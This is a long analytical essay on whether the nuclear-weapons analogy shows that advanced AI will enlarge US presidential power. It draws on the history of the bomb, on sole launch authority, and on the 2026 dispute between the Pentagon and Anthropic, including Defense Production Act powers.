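# Where the nuclear analogy fails for executive control of advanced AI

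## How the bomb enlarged presidential power

The nuclear analogy in debates over artificial intelligence is the inference that because AI resembles nuclear weapons in some respects, governments will control it as they control the bomb, or it will shift power as the bomb did. The claim about power relies on American history. After 1945 the president gained personal command of the atomic arsenal, and a number of historians hold that the whole executive grew with it. The executive is the head of government and the agencies answering to that person, which in the United States means the president and the executive branch. Most people who invoke the comparison seem to underestimate how hard it is to tell whether the bomb caused the executive's growth or arrived when that growth was already under way.

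The historian Garry Wills makes the best-known case that the bomb enlarged presidential power in *Bomb Power* (2010). During the Second World War the government built the bomb in secret, with money that Congress had not authorised, under a general, Leslie Groves, who answered to almost nobody. The project's success excused these methods. An American president's emergency powers usually lapse with the war that produced them, but this time the Cold War followed at once and the emergency continued. The president alone gained power over the bomb, on the ground that a Soviet attack would leave no time to consult anyone. Guarding the weapon then required classification, clearances, loyalty tests and surveillance. Delivering it required bombers, submarines, missiles and bases around the world, in countries whose governments had to stay friendly. Congress would gladly have granted authority to fight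 in Korea, but in 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised President Harry Truman not to ask for it, because asking would weaken his claim to the power to act instantly. Wills argues that from then on the nuclear justification covered conventional wars as well.

Wills was extending an older account. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who had served in the Kennedy White House, published *The Imperial Presidency* in 1973, during the Watergate scandal. He attributed the growth of presidential power to two centuries of war and foreign crisis. In his account, each crisis left precedents for the next president, and Congress surrendered power about as often as presidents seized it. The bomb is part of that account, but Wills treats it as the origin of everything that followed. If Schlesinger is right, presidential power grew largely because of fear of war rather than the technology itself,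 and another powerful technology need not have the same effect.

Readers who know the physics have found Wills careless. *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'* lists errors from the book's first 26 pages. Wills puts Leo Szilard and I. I. Rabi among the recruits to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but Rabi turned the job down and nobody asked Szilard. Wills also seems not to know that the Hanford works in Washington state manufactured plutonium, or how far Soviet spying had progressed by 1945. Bernstein, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, concedes that these errors don't affect Wills's thesis.

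### The money

By the end of the war the Manhattan Project, Groves's organisation, had spent about $2.2 billion on plants and new towns in three states and on research in university laboratories, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Robert Patterson of the War Department explained in a 1945 memorandum, put online by the research institute IEER (2015), that the money came from sums Congress had voted to the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund blandly named "Expediting Production". When the department wanted more, he wrote, officials met a House appropriations subcommittee in secret, mentioned the project in general terms and explained that it was the reason for such large requests. Wills therefore overstates somewhat when he maintains that Congress authorised none of the spending and knew nothing about it.

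In 1944, Congress approved $800 million for the bomb through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When Harry Truman, then a senator, grew curious about the spending, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

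Congress appropriated the money, and eight members gave a kind of consent, but they could not consent for Congress as a whole. The Constitution also requires the government to publish a regular account of its spending. Bernstein, who rejects most of the book's larger argument, agrees with Wills that the government built the bomb unconstitutionally. This first link is well documented, provided the claim is that Congress as a body did not know what it was paying for.

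Bernstein compares the bomb with wartime radar, which was also secret. Rabi told him that a clearance for radar was harder to get than one for Los Alamos, yet the government developed radar on the books. Secrecy alone therefore does not explain why the government kept the bomb out of ordinary accounting. Bernstein tentatively attributes the difference to the stakes, since the great fear at the time was that Germany would build the bomb first.

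### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

After the war, the government had to decide who would own the wartime bomb program. The Army backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have set up a commission under a powerful administrator and deputy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Senate balked because the president could fill both posts with military officers if he declared a security threat. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill, and Congress passed a rival one by Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

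Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission run by five commissioners, whom the president chose with the Senate's consent. An executive order of 31 December 1946, which PocketLaw reprints, transferred to the commission all the government's fissionable material, every atomic weapon and weapon part, and the plants that made them. Private firms could not own fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build any nuclear weapon.

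Section 6 of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act let the president order the commission to hand weapons over to the military for "such use as he deems necessary" to defend the country. It also let him allow the forces to make or acquire weapons themselves. Wills treats this as the moment the office changed for good, in a passage that the historian Paul Boyer singles out in a review, The American Scholar's *The Imbalance of Power*. The wording does not support that reading. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out, in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that the section deals with manufacture and custody (who physically holds the weapons). It does not settle who may order their use.

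The Truman administration interpreted the law as giving the president sole authority to use the bomb, although the statute had no such clause. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a statement by Truman that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use. The White House issued it on 30 November 1950, after Truman had told reporters that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under "active consideration". A State Department paper of 1951 repeated that the power was his by statute, and Congress let this interpretation stand.

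In 1954 the U.S. Congress opened a state-owned field to industry by rewriting the law so that private companies could build and own reactors under licence from the commission. The section on weapons hardly changed. The government also kept title to the reactors' fuel until 1964, as it did to all "special nuclear material", the statute's name for plutonium and enriched uranium. Even the law that ended this rule left the commission's powers of control and regulation intact, according to the notes on CustomsMobile.

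### One person's decision

Sole authority is the president's power to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Wills attributes it to the need for speed, but the documents Knight-Boyle has gathered are evidence against this explanation, at least for the first several years.

Truman did not directly order the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the directive of 25 July 1945, which instructed the air commander to drop the first bomb when the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as they became ready. Groves later described the president's part as one of noninterference. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that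 he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that same morning, which presumably also influenced his decision.

For the next three years, Truman worried most about his own military. The early bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. In July 1948, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, he refused to give the services custody of the stockpile because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use it. That September, eleven months before the first Soviet bomb test, the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a policy paper that reserved the decision for the president. The rule therefore predates the threat that Wills gives as its reason, and its first purpose was to restrain the military.

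Presidential control of the bomb quickly became entrenched. In December 1950, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington to seek a written promise of consultation before any atomic strike. Truman would put in writing only a "desire" to keep him informed.

The need for speed became part of the argument in the 1950s, but its first effect was to reduce the president's control. Communications were poor and warning systems barely existed, so Dwight Eisenhower delegated authority in advance. From 1956 air defence forces could use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and by 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. Standing orders also provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut these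 arrangements back in 1968, and the last formal delegation seems to have ended in 1992. The need for speed supported sole presidential authority in the way Wills describes only once the equipment existed to reach a president anywhere within minutes.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no concurrence from the military or Congress to order a nuclear strike, and neither can overrule the order. A military aide carries a satchel, the "football", with a menu of prepared strikes. The president picks one, or asks for another if time allows, and proves his identity with a code from a card. A command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, then turns the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after their crews receive it, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Each squadron of fifty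 land-based missiles has five two-officer launch crews, and only two crews need to turn their keys, so the other three could refuse without stopping the launch. If the order answers an incoming attack, the president would probably have under ten minutes to decide. On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, Wellerstein finds it odd that commanders need a second person to authorise a launch while the commander-in-chief does not.

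This power has limits, but they depend on people's judgment. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, and the law of armed conflict requires that a strike be necessary, proportionate and aimed at military targets. General Robert Kehler, who once headed the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have questioned an order that came without warning. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to change such an order more often than to stop it. Underground missile crews cannot judge whether an order is legal because they do not know why it was given. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff planner, worries less about a president who goes mad in peacetime than about one who is erratic during a war, when far more strikes would arguably be lawful.

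Bernstein says he is of two minds about whether this concentration of power is wise. In January 1950 Truman alone decided on a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of nearly all the scientists on the panel convened to consider it. But Bernstein also credits the same concentration of power with the dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, who had wanted to use nuclear weapons against the Chinese in Korea, and he asks what better system Wills has in mind. This step of the argument still holds as a description, because one person can start a nuclear war.

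### From the bomb to other wars

In December 2008 an interviewer asked Vice President Dick Cheney whether anything a president does in wartime to protect the country is legal. Cheney said that, as a general proposition, it is. A little later he brought up the nuclear football and said a president could launch a devastating attack and "doesn't have to check with anybody". Thomas Powers (2010), in a review of Garry Wills's *Bomb Power*, treats this exchange as the crux of the book. If a president may destroy a country without asking anyone, it is hard to explain why he should ask before doing anything smaller. Cheney and Wills agree that presidents have drawn this inference, which Cheney welcomed and Wills dreads.

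Secrecy is the better supported of the two links between the bomb and presidential power in the rest of government. Aftergood (2014), a specialist in official secrecy, credits the Manhattan Project with pioneering or refining the practices of later secret programmes: dividing information so that few people see the whole, "black" budgets, cover stories for facilities, and telling Congress as little as possible. Wills gives an example of how such practices affect debate. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised a Senate committee to give sanctions longer to work. According to Wills, Secretary of State James Baker told the same committee the next day that Crowe's opinion was worthless because he no longer had a clearance and could not read the cables.

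The methods' descent from the bomb project is well documented, but the government may well have adopted them without it, since a hostile Soviet Union with a large conventional army would have been reason enough to keep secrets and run spies. Coffey, in a review of *Bomb Power*, argues that Wills emphasizes psychology when he should emphasize the Cold War, and that he explains everything by a single cause. Boyer is more sympathetic, but still thinks the plots against foreign leaders had more to do with American economic interests and dominance than with the bomb.

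The events of 2026 showed that presidents can, in practice, begin a war alone. In February Donald Trump ordered an attack on Iran without Congress's approval (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*, Associated Press). In June the Senate voted 50–48 to direct him to withdraw American forces, as the House had already done by 215–208, but the resolution lacked the force of law (The Week, 2026, *Trump vs Congress*). The fighting continued, and in October *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reported that American troops were still dying. Anderson (2026) judged in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that even the Democrats' victory in the November elections did not create a straightforward way to end the conflict.

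This does not show that the bomb is the reason. What happened in June is partly explained by a procedural rule that did not originate with nuclear weapons. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, lawyers have generally held that a resolution cannot bind the president if it never goes to him for signature. Congress therefore needs either two-thirds of each house to override a veto or the will to refuse funding.

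Presidents were also stretching the war power long before 1945. Thomas Jefferson sent a naval force against the Barbary pirates in 1801 and informed Congress, and Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Wills knows these cases and reasonably considers them small compared with what came later. But they show that presidential power was already growing before the bomb, and Coffey quotes Alexander Hamilton, one of the Constitution's leading advocates, as observing that war by its nature increases executive power at the legislature's expense.

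Congress has also voted to give presidents a great deal of power. In October 2002, after months to consider the question, large majorities authorised George W. Bush to use force against Iraq as he judged necessary. Wills attributes the vote to "the Bomb". Powers lists several other reasons: fear of looking weak, a wish to punish somebody for the attacks of September 2001, and the assumption that the president must know something. He also notes that the bomb in question was one Saddam Hussein was supposedly building. Fear of an enemy's weapon can enlarge a president's power, but through a different mechanism from the authority he gains by commanding his own country's weapons.

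Some of the evidence counts against the thesis. Wills includes drafting striking railway workers and seizing the steel mills among the powers that the new emergency gave Truman, but Truman failed at both. The Supreme Court blocked the steel seizure in 1952, when American troops were fighting in Korea and the president had held sole authority over nuclear weapons for four years. Boyer observes that much of the executive's growth at home, through bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission, has domestic causes unrelated to the bomb. Bernstein calls tying every abuse of the office to the bomb "procrustean", and the word seems about right for this last link. Acheson's advice over Korea does show officials applying the argument from speed to a conventional war, but nobody has shown that presidents would have waited for Congress without that argument.

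### Three terms from AI

As far as outsiders can tell, AI has not entered the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that it must never replace human judgement in that decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to build AI directly into nuclear command, but expected it to influence the intelligence that leaders see. The nuclear analogy, however, concerns AI as a technology in its own right, and discussing it requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusting the many billions of numbers inside until the results improve. The finished numbers, called weights, are for practical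 purposes the model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Compute means both the computing work needed to train or run a model and the hardware used for it, mostly specialised chips in large data centres. Training a frontier model takes an immense amount of compute, running it for a single user takes far less, and copying the weights takes hardly any.

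## The argument from the bomb to AI, and what control means

American officials already describe AI in the language of the bomb project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Most of this talk is about how hard the country should try. People rarely spell out the further inference about presidential power, which runs roughly as follows:

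1. The bomb strengthened the executive because the state owned it, its material was scarce, the knowledge of how to build it was secret, its use was rare, and decisions about it were urgent.
2. Advanced AI shares those features.
3. So AI will strengthen the executive in the same way.

The history already gives some reason to doubt premise 1. There is decent evidence that state ownership and secrecy were causes. The evidence for urgency is weaker, since sole authority predates the first Soviet bomb and Schlesinger gives fear of war more weight than any feature of the weapon.

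### Which premise each difference attacks

Private ownership of AI contradicts premise 2. Tooze (2026), in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a newspaper column published in Arabic, calls the wartime project a model of state industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Private firms also profited from the bomb, but the government owned what they built. Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and much of it went to contractors.

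Model weights and know-how spread across borders, which undermines the claim about secrecy and part of the claim about scarcity. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) saw a real likeness in what it takes to build each technology, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and training an advanced model needs specialised chips, both of which are finite. At the time, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. Premise 2 is therefore partly true of making a frontier model, but mostly false of keeping it from others afterwards.

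Civilians use AI every day, which contradicts the claim that its use is rare. Civilian AI also lacks a dividing line that made nuclear technology easier to police. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, as Klyman and Piliero point out, but no similar technical boundary separates harmless AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help somebody make a neurotoxin.

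Urgency means two different things in this argument. A president facing incoming missiles has minutes to decide whether to use a weapon that already exists. Officials who invoke the Manhattan Project mean that the country has perhaps a few years to build something before a rival does. Only the first kind of urgency explains why one person should decide alone. The Modern War Institute adds that the effects of Hiroshima were immediate and visible, while even a powerful AI might take years to spread through the economy. A rival's progress might also be hard to see. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by catching radioactive debris on paper filters, and AI development is unlikely to leave comparable evidence. If nobody can say when the danger will arrive, it is a poor reason to let one person act within minutes, but it could be used to justify a permanent emergency, which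 is what worried Wills.

AI can do the work of government in peacetime, which matters to the conclusion but not to premise 2. Nuclear weapons cannot screen visa applicants or audit tax returns. If AI lets a president do such work with fewer officials, or do far more of it, the executive gains power in a way that the bomb did not make possible. A critic who shows that AI is private, hard to contain and in everyday use has therefore refuted only the "in the same way" part of the conclusion. The argument fails, but AI may still strengthen the executive.

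### The analogy as a method

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these groups is about how power is divided between a president and the rest of the government, so the most careful research on the analogy has barely addressed the inference this report examines.

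Hatz defends the analogy against the common complaint that the two technologies are too different, arguing that most of its uses don't depend on close likeness. It supplies concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which rivals refrain from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. Finally, the analogy makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once discussed equally radical ones.

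This defence seems right for Hatz's three uses of the analogy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict. The claim that AI will shift power as the bomb did is a claim about causes, so it needs the likeness that those three uses can do without. Hatz also reports that researchers in the field acknowledge they have only one nuclear age to learn from and can't rerun it without the bomb. Her sample is probably somewhat biased in favour of the analogy, because she left out works that don't examine a nuclear case in enough depth and works that make no recommendations for AI. Those criteria would exclude many works that only criticise the analogy.

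Su and Jia (2025), in *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, an article in Chinese, are much more critical of the analogy. They argue that a sound analogy matches the deeper relations within two things, not their surface features. People group AI with the bomb because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that is all they have in common, and it doesn't explain how either one works. Nuclear regulators know what the dangers are, though they may not know where to find them, while nobody can reliably list the dangers of AI in advance. Su and Jia also cite the environmental campaigner Denis Hayes, who wrote in the 1970s that nuclear power requires central authority while solar power suits loose self-organisation. They place AI nearer to solar power. That fits the use of AI better than its production, since frontier models are trained in large, centralised data centres.

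They also distinguish people who use a historical analogy because they believe it from those who use it because it favours a policy they already want. Either way, comparing AI to the bomb tends to make AI a security matter, and research on security matters tends to become closed. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* similarly warned that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. If these critics are right, the analogy could expand executive power even though it is false, because officials who accept it will ask for secrecy and emergency powers. Something like this happened in 1950, when Acheson applied the argument for instant nuclear decisions to a conventional war in Korea.

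Klyman and Piliero's article of September 2024 included a table of ten similarities and ten differences. Most of the similarities concern what the technologies can do to the world. Both pose catastrophic risks, have military applications and could transform warfare. Many of the differences concern how people make and hold them. AI at the time was decentralised, often openly available, led by the private sector and getting much cheaper. In 2023, firms built 51 notable models and governments built two. Nearly all the features in premise 1 concern how the technologies are made and held, so someone could accept every similarity in the table and still have almost no reason to believe premise 2.

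The same problem affects more recent defences. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than the Industrial Revolution because of the systemic risks, the brinkmanship of the early years and the weakness of the institutions in charge. Those are good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't show who will end up commanding it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against the analogy because AI is too general-purpose and the comparison encourages inflated hopes of controlling the spread of models, but stopping the spread is only one of the things "control" can mean.

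### Four kinds of control

- Possession is holding the technology, so that the holder needs nobody's permission to reach it.
- Denial is stopping others from having it.
- Direction is deciding what its makers do, including what they build, change, sell or withdraw.
- Own use is putting the technology to work for one's own ends.

A government can have one of these without the others, as three familiar cases show. It is easy to assume otherwise, perhaps because the wartime bomb project combined them for a while.

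A nuclear launch order is the purest form of own use, in which the government uses a technology itself. The president can begin a nuclear war within minutes because the government owns the warheads and missiles and commands the crews. The order does not require directing the makers, since the firms that built the missiles have no part in the decision. It also does not give the president the power of denial, which is the ability to keep the weapons from others. The United States lost its monopoly in 1949, and eight other countries now have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, whose weapons the president cannot take away.

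With a commercial reactor, the pattern is almost the reverse. A power company usually owns the plant and sells the electricity, and the government is at most another customer. But the government has a strong form of denial, because nobody may operate a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. Abroad, Klyman and Piliero describe arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich their own. The government also has partial direction, since the commission can order repairs or shut a plant down but does not choose who gets the electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) notes that private firms have worked in the field since the Manhattan Project, though historically under strong federal guidance and oversight.

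The US government has nearly every kind of control over GPS except the ability to deny it to others. The military owns and runs the satellites, uses them to guide troops and weapons, and sets the specifications that contractors build to. But anyone with a cheap receiver can use the civilian signal. The government deliberately made that signal less accurate until 2000, when President Bill Clinton ended the practice, and the newest satellites lack the feature. The military still has encrypted signals and can jam the civilian one locally, but switching the civilian signal off everywhere would hurt American airlines, banks and phone networks along with any enemy.

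A frontier model permits combinations that none of these cases has. An agency can use a model without possessing it, by sending requests to the developer's computers, but it then depends on the developer's terms. It can also possess a model without denying it to others, because copying the weights leaves the original where it was. A government with a model's weights may therefore be one of thousands of holders, whereas nobody else could hold a bomb while the Army held it.

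### The state and the president

In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, got into a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over who decides what the military may do with them. The dispute led to the most influential recent version of the argument from the bomb, Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment* in Stratechery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson replied, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. Thompson starts from the claim that international law is ultimately a matter of power. He argues that some capabilities are great enough to limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb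 Iran but not North Korea. As Wiblin, a critic of the argument, restates it, to the extent that AI is such a capability, a company that builds it is constructing a power base that could rival the US military.

Thompson may well be right about how states behave, but his argument is about nation states and gives no reason why control should go to a president in particular. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes up his point that the government is democratically elected and Anthropic is not, while granting that the administration stepped outside established norms. Congress is also elected, and it could set the terms for military AI by statute, with courts deciding whether an agency had broken them. Control by Congress or the courts would still be state control, but it might leave the president with less freedom than before.

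Even with the bomb, moving from state control to presidential control was a political choice. Sole authority began as an interpretation of a statute, and Congress let it stand. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. The physics of the weapon is the same in those countries, so it doesn't explain why the United States lets the president decide alone.

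The distinction matters for the civilian cases as well. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a five-member body with some independence from the White House, and Congress can give it orders. CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* recommends that Congress direct the commission to license reactors faster at certain sites. The unitary executive theory is the constitutional view that the president alone holds all federal executive power and may fully direct it. Under that theory, the commission should not be independent of the White House, and control by the commission would be control by the president. GPS belongs to the military, but a statute requires the secretary of defense to provide the civilian signal worldwide without charging users, so a president who wanted to charge for it would need Congress to change the law.

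The administration has sometimes acted on AI without Congress while invoking the prestige of a project that Congress paid for. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* makes this complaint about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build an AI platform for science with private partners, which the White House has likened to the Manhattan Project. It points out that in the original project the government owned the bomb and Congress had declared war. The contrast is fair on ownership but slightly overstates Congress's consent, since few legislators knew what they were funding.

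Gibbons finds the closest parallel to sole authority in the frontier AI companies, where the chief executive alone decides whether to release a model that could eventually contribute to harm on an enormous scale. She thinks the nuclear comparison is useful mainly as a warning about such concentrated authority. The parallel is loose, since a release does damage only through what other people later do with the model. But on her reading, the chief executive needs nobody else's approval, and the president is among those who have to respond to the decision.

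## Private ownership and commercial incentive

DuPont, the chemical company, built the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Groves recruited the company late in 1942 because the physicists had never built anything on that scale. Its directors wanted no profit because senators had accused DuPont in the 1930s of getting rich from the First World War. The government owned the reactors and the plutonium, and DuPont gave up any claim to patents. Its engineers influenced the design by adding about 500 fuel channels to the 1,500 the physicists had asked for, and the first reactor could not have reached full power without the extra channels. But DuPont had no say over what the Army did with the plutonium, and in 1946 it handed Hanford over to another contractor, General Electric.

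A frontier AI company owns the weights of its models, decides who may run them, and pays for the work with investors' money and customers' fees. Federal contracts are a small part of its funding. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay by the journalist Spencer Ackerman in his newsletter Forever Wars. The essay *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic alone had raised $3.5 billion in one round early that year. That is more than four times the four contracts' combined maximum. *Two Anthropics* also puts the company's value at $380 billion by February 2026 and its revenue at roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, the Pentagon contract's maximum was about a week's revenue.

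Private finance also removes a check that Congress had over the bomb. Congress could have stopped the project in 1944 by refusing to fund it, but an AI company can build its next model without a vote in Congress. Congress does not gain whatever power the president loses to private ownership.

### What the owner decides

Presidents decided which nuclear weapons the country would build, when to test them and which allies could have them. AI companies make the equivalent decisions themselves, largely with paying customers in mind. They build general-purpose models because programmers, offices and the public will pay for them, and the military mostly gets a version of the same product. They also decide when to release a model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it thought the model was too powerful to release to the public immediately (Adam Thierer, *The United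 States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, R Street Institute, 2026). Companies also choose whom to serve and on what terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon originally accepted (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

Gibbons compares a company head's power over AI releases to the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and sees the same public unease about both. She is right that no outsider has to consent to a release, but "sole" is too strong, because a board can dismiss a company head overnight and no board can do that to a president. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

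Competition narrows the owner's choice, even at a company that describes itself as an AI safety lab. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. *Two Anthropics* summarises the company's reasoning that a lab that cares about safety has to be commercially competitive, because otherwise labs that care less will build the most advanced models. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep building stronger models and finding customers for them. DuPont's fee at Hanford was one dollar regardless of how the bomb turned out, so it had no such reason.

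Private ownership seems to give the executive less possession of AI than of nuclear weapons. The strongest models in the country belong to firms, and officials depend heavily on those firms to learn what the models can do. It is harder to judge whether private ownership also weakens the executive's power to direct what firms do, because a president may still be able to give orders about models the government does not own. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls (licensing rules for technology that goes to foreigners) to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

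### Would the state tolerate it?

Ben Thompson does not expect the companies' independence to last. In Stratechery he argues that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, either Anthropic must accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want the company destroyed, and he granted in March 2026 that the models available then did not rival the armed forces. He also agrees with Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, that elected leaders should regulate the military. But he says his argument does not depend on democracy, because the United States will not tolerate an independent power structure on that scale.

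The investment firm a16z has published a thought experiment that appeals to the same intuition. In it, a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer says that he and the board are uneasy about using it on Japanese cities, and that for now the government can have only conditional access. Most readers will presumably feel that no wartime government would accept this.

M.G. Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, rejects the comparison because a bomb can only destroy, or deter by threatening to destroy, whereas even people who fear AI accept that it has good uses. He adds that anyone who takes the analogy seriously should want the government to take over production, which he thought nobody serious was proposing. By June 2026, however, Senator Bernie Sanders was arguing that the government should own half of each large AI company.

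Others object to the politics. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called Thompson's column a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber, who quotes Patel, reads the column as a case against rule by corporations, but remarks that Congress is absent from the affair. The blog Birchtree accuses Thompson of approving of the government forcing a company to obey. The accusation is partly fair, because Thompson moves from predicting that the state will win to advising Anthropic to give in.

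Another problem with Thompson's argument is that courts can order the US executive to stop, whereas he takes his premise from relations between states, where nobody can enforce the law against the strong. This difference appears in his own discussion of the Pentagon's decision to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier's products from specified government work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. That would have ruined Anthropic, which rents its computers from military contractors, but Thompson notes that the law covers only work under government contracts. In the autumn Amodei was still running Anthropic, and the company was promoting a draft bill on AI regulation. Thompson may still be right about some far stronger model, but for now, what a president can do to an AI company depends on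 what Congress has authorised.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, comes closer than any other statute to letting a president command an AI company. Dan Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the Act seems to provide for fairly heavy-handed control of the economy, and recommends it to any future socialist president. Both parties have stretched the Act, and Colin Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how it went from a wartime measure to a general tool of presidential intervention as the definition of national defence widened.

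Title I contains the compulsory powers. The president can move government orders to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do routinely. An AI company would then have to serve the Pentagon first, with the same product that everyone else gets. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, finds that presidents have otherwise barely used it.

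On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I of the Act, and that whether an order was legal would depend on what it required. Joe Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but under a different title and only to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

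The milder demand would be for Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities don't change. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't sell. The distinction matters because the Act does not clearly require companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply, and by default the regulations let them refuse such orders. Courts have also become suspicious of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes, which is why Donald Trump lost most of his emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein nevertheless thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

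A harsher order would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits, which looks much more like demanding a new product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one magistrate judge refused to order it because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does grant a power to compel. But Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices protected by the First Amendment, a question the courts have not settled.

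The Act also sets conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions restrain the president less than they appear to, because he makes the findings himself.

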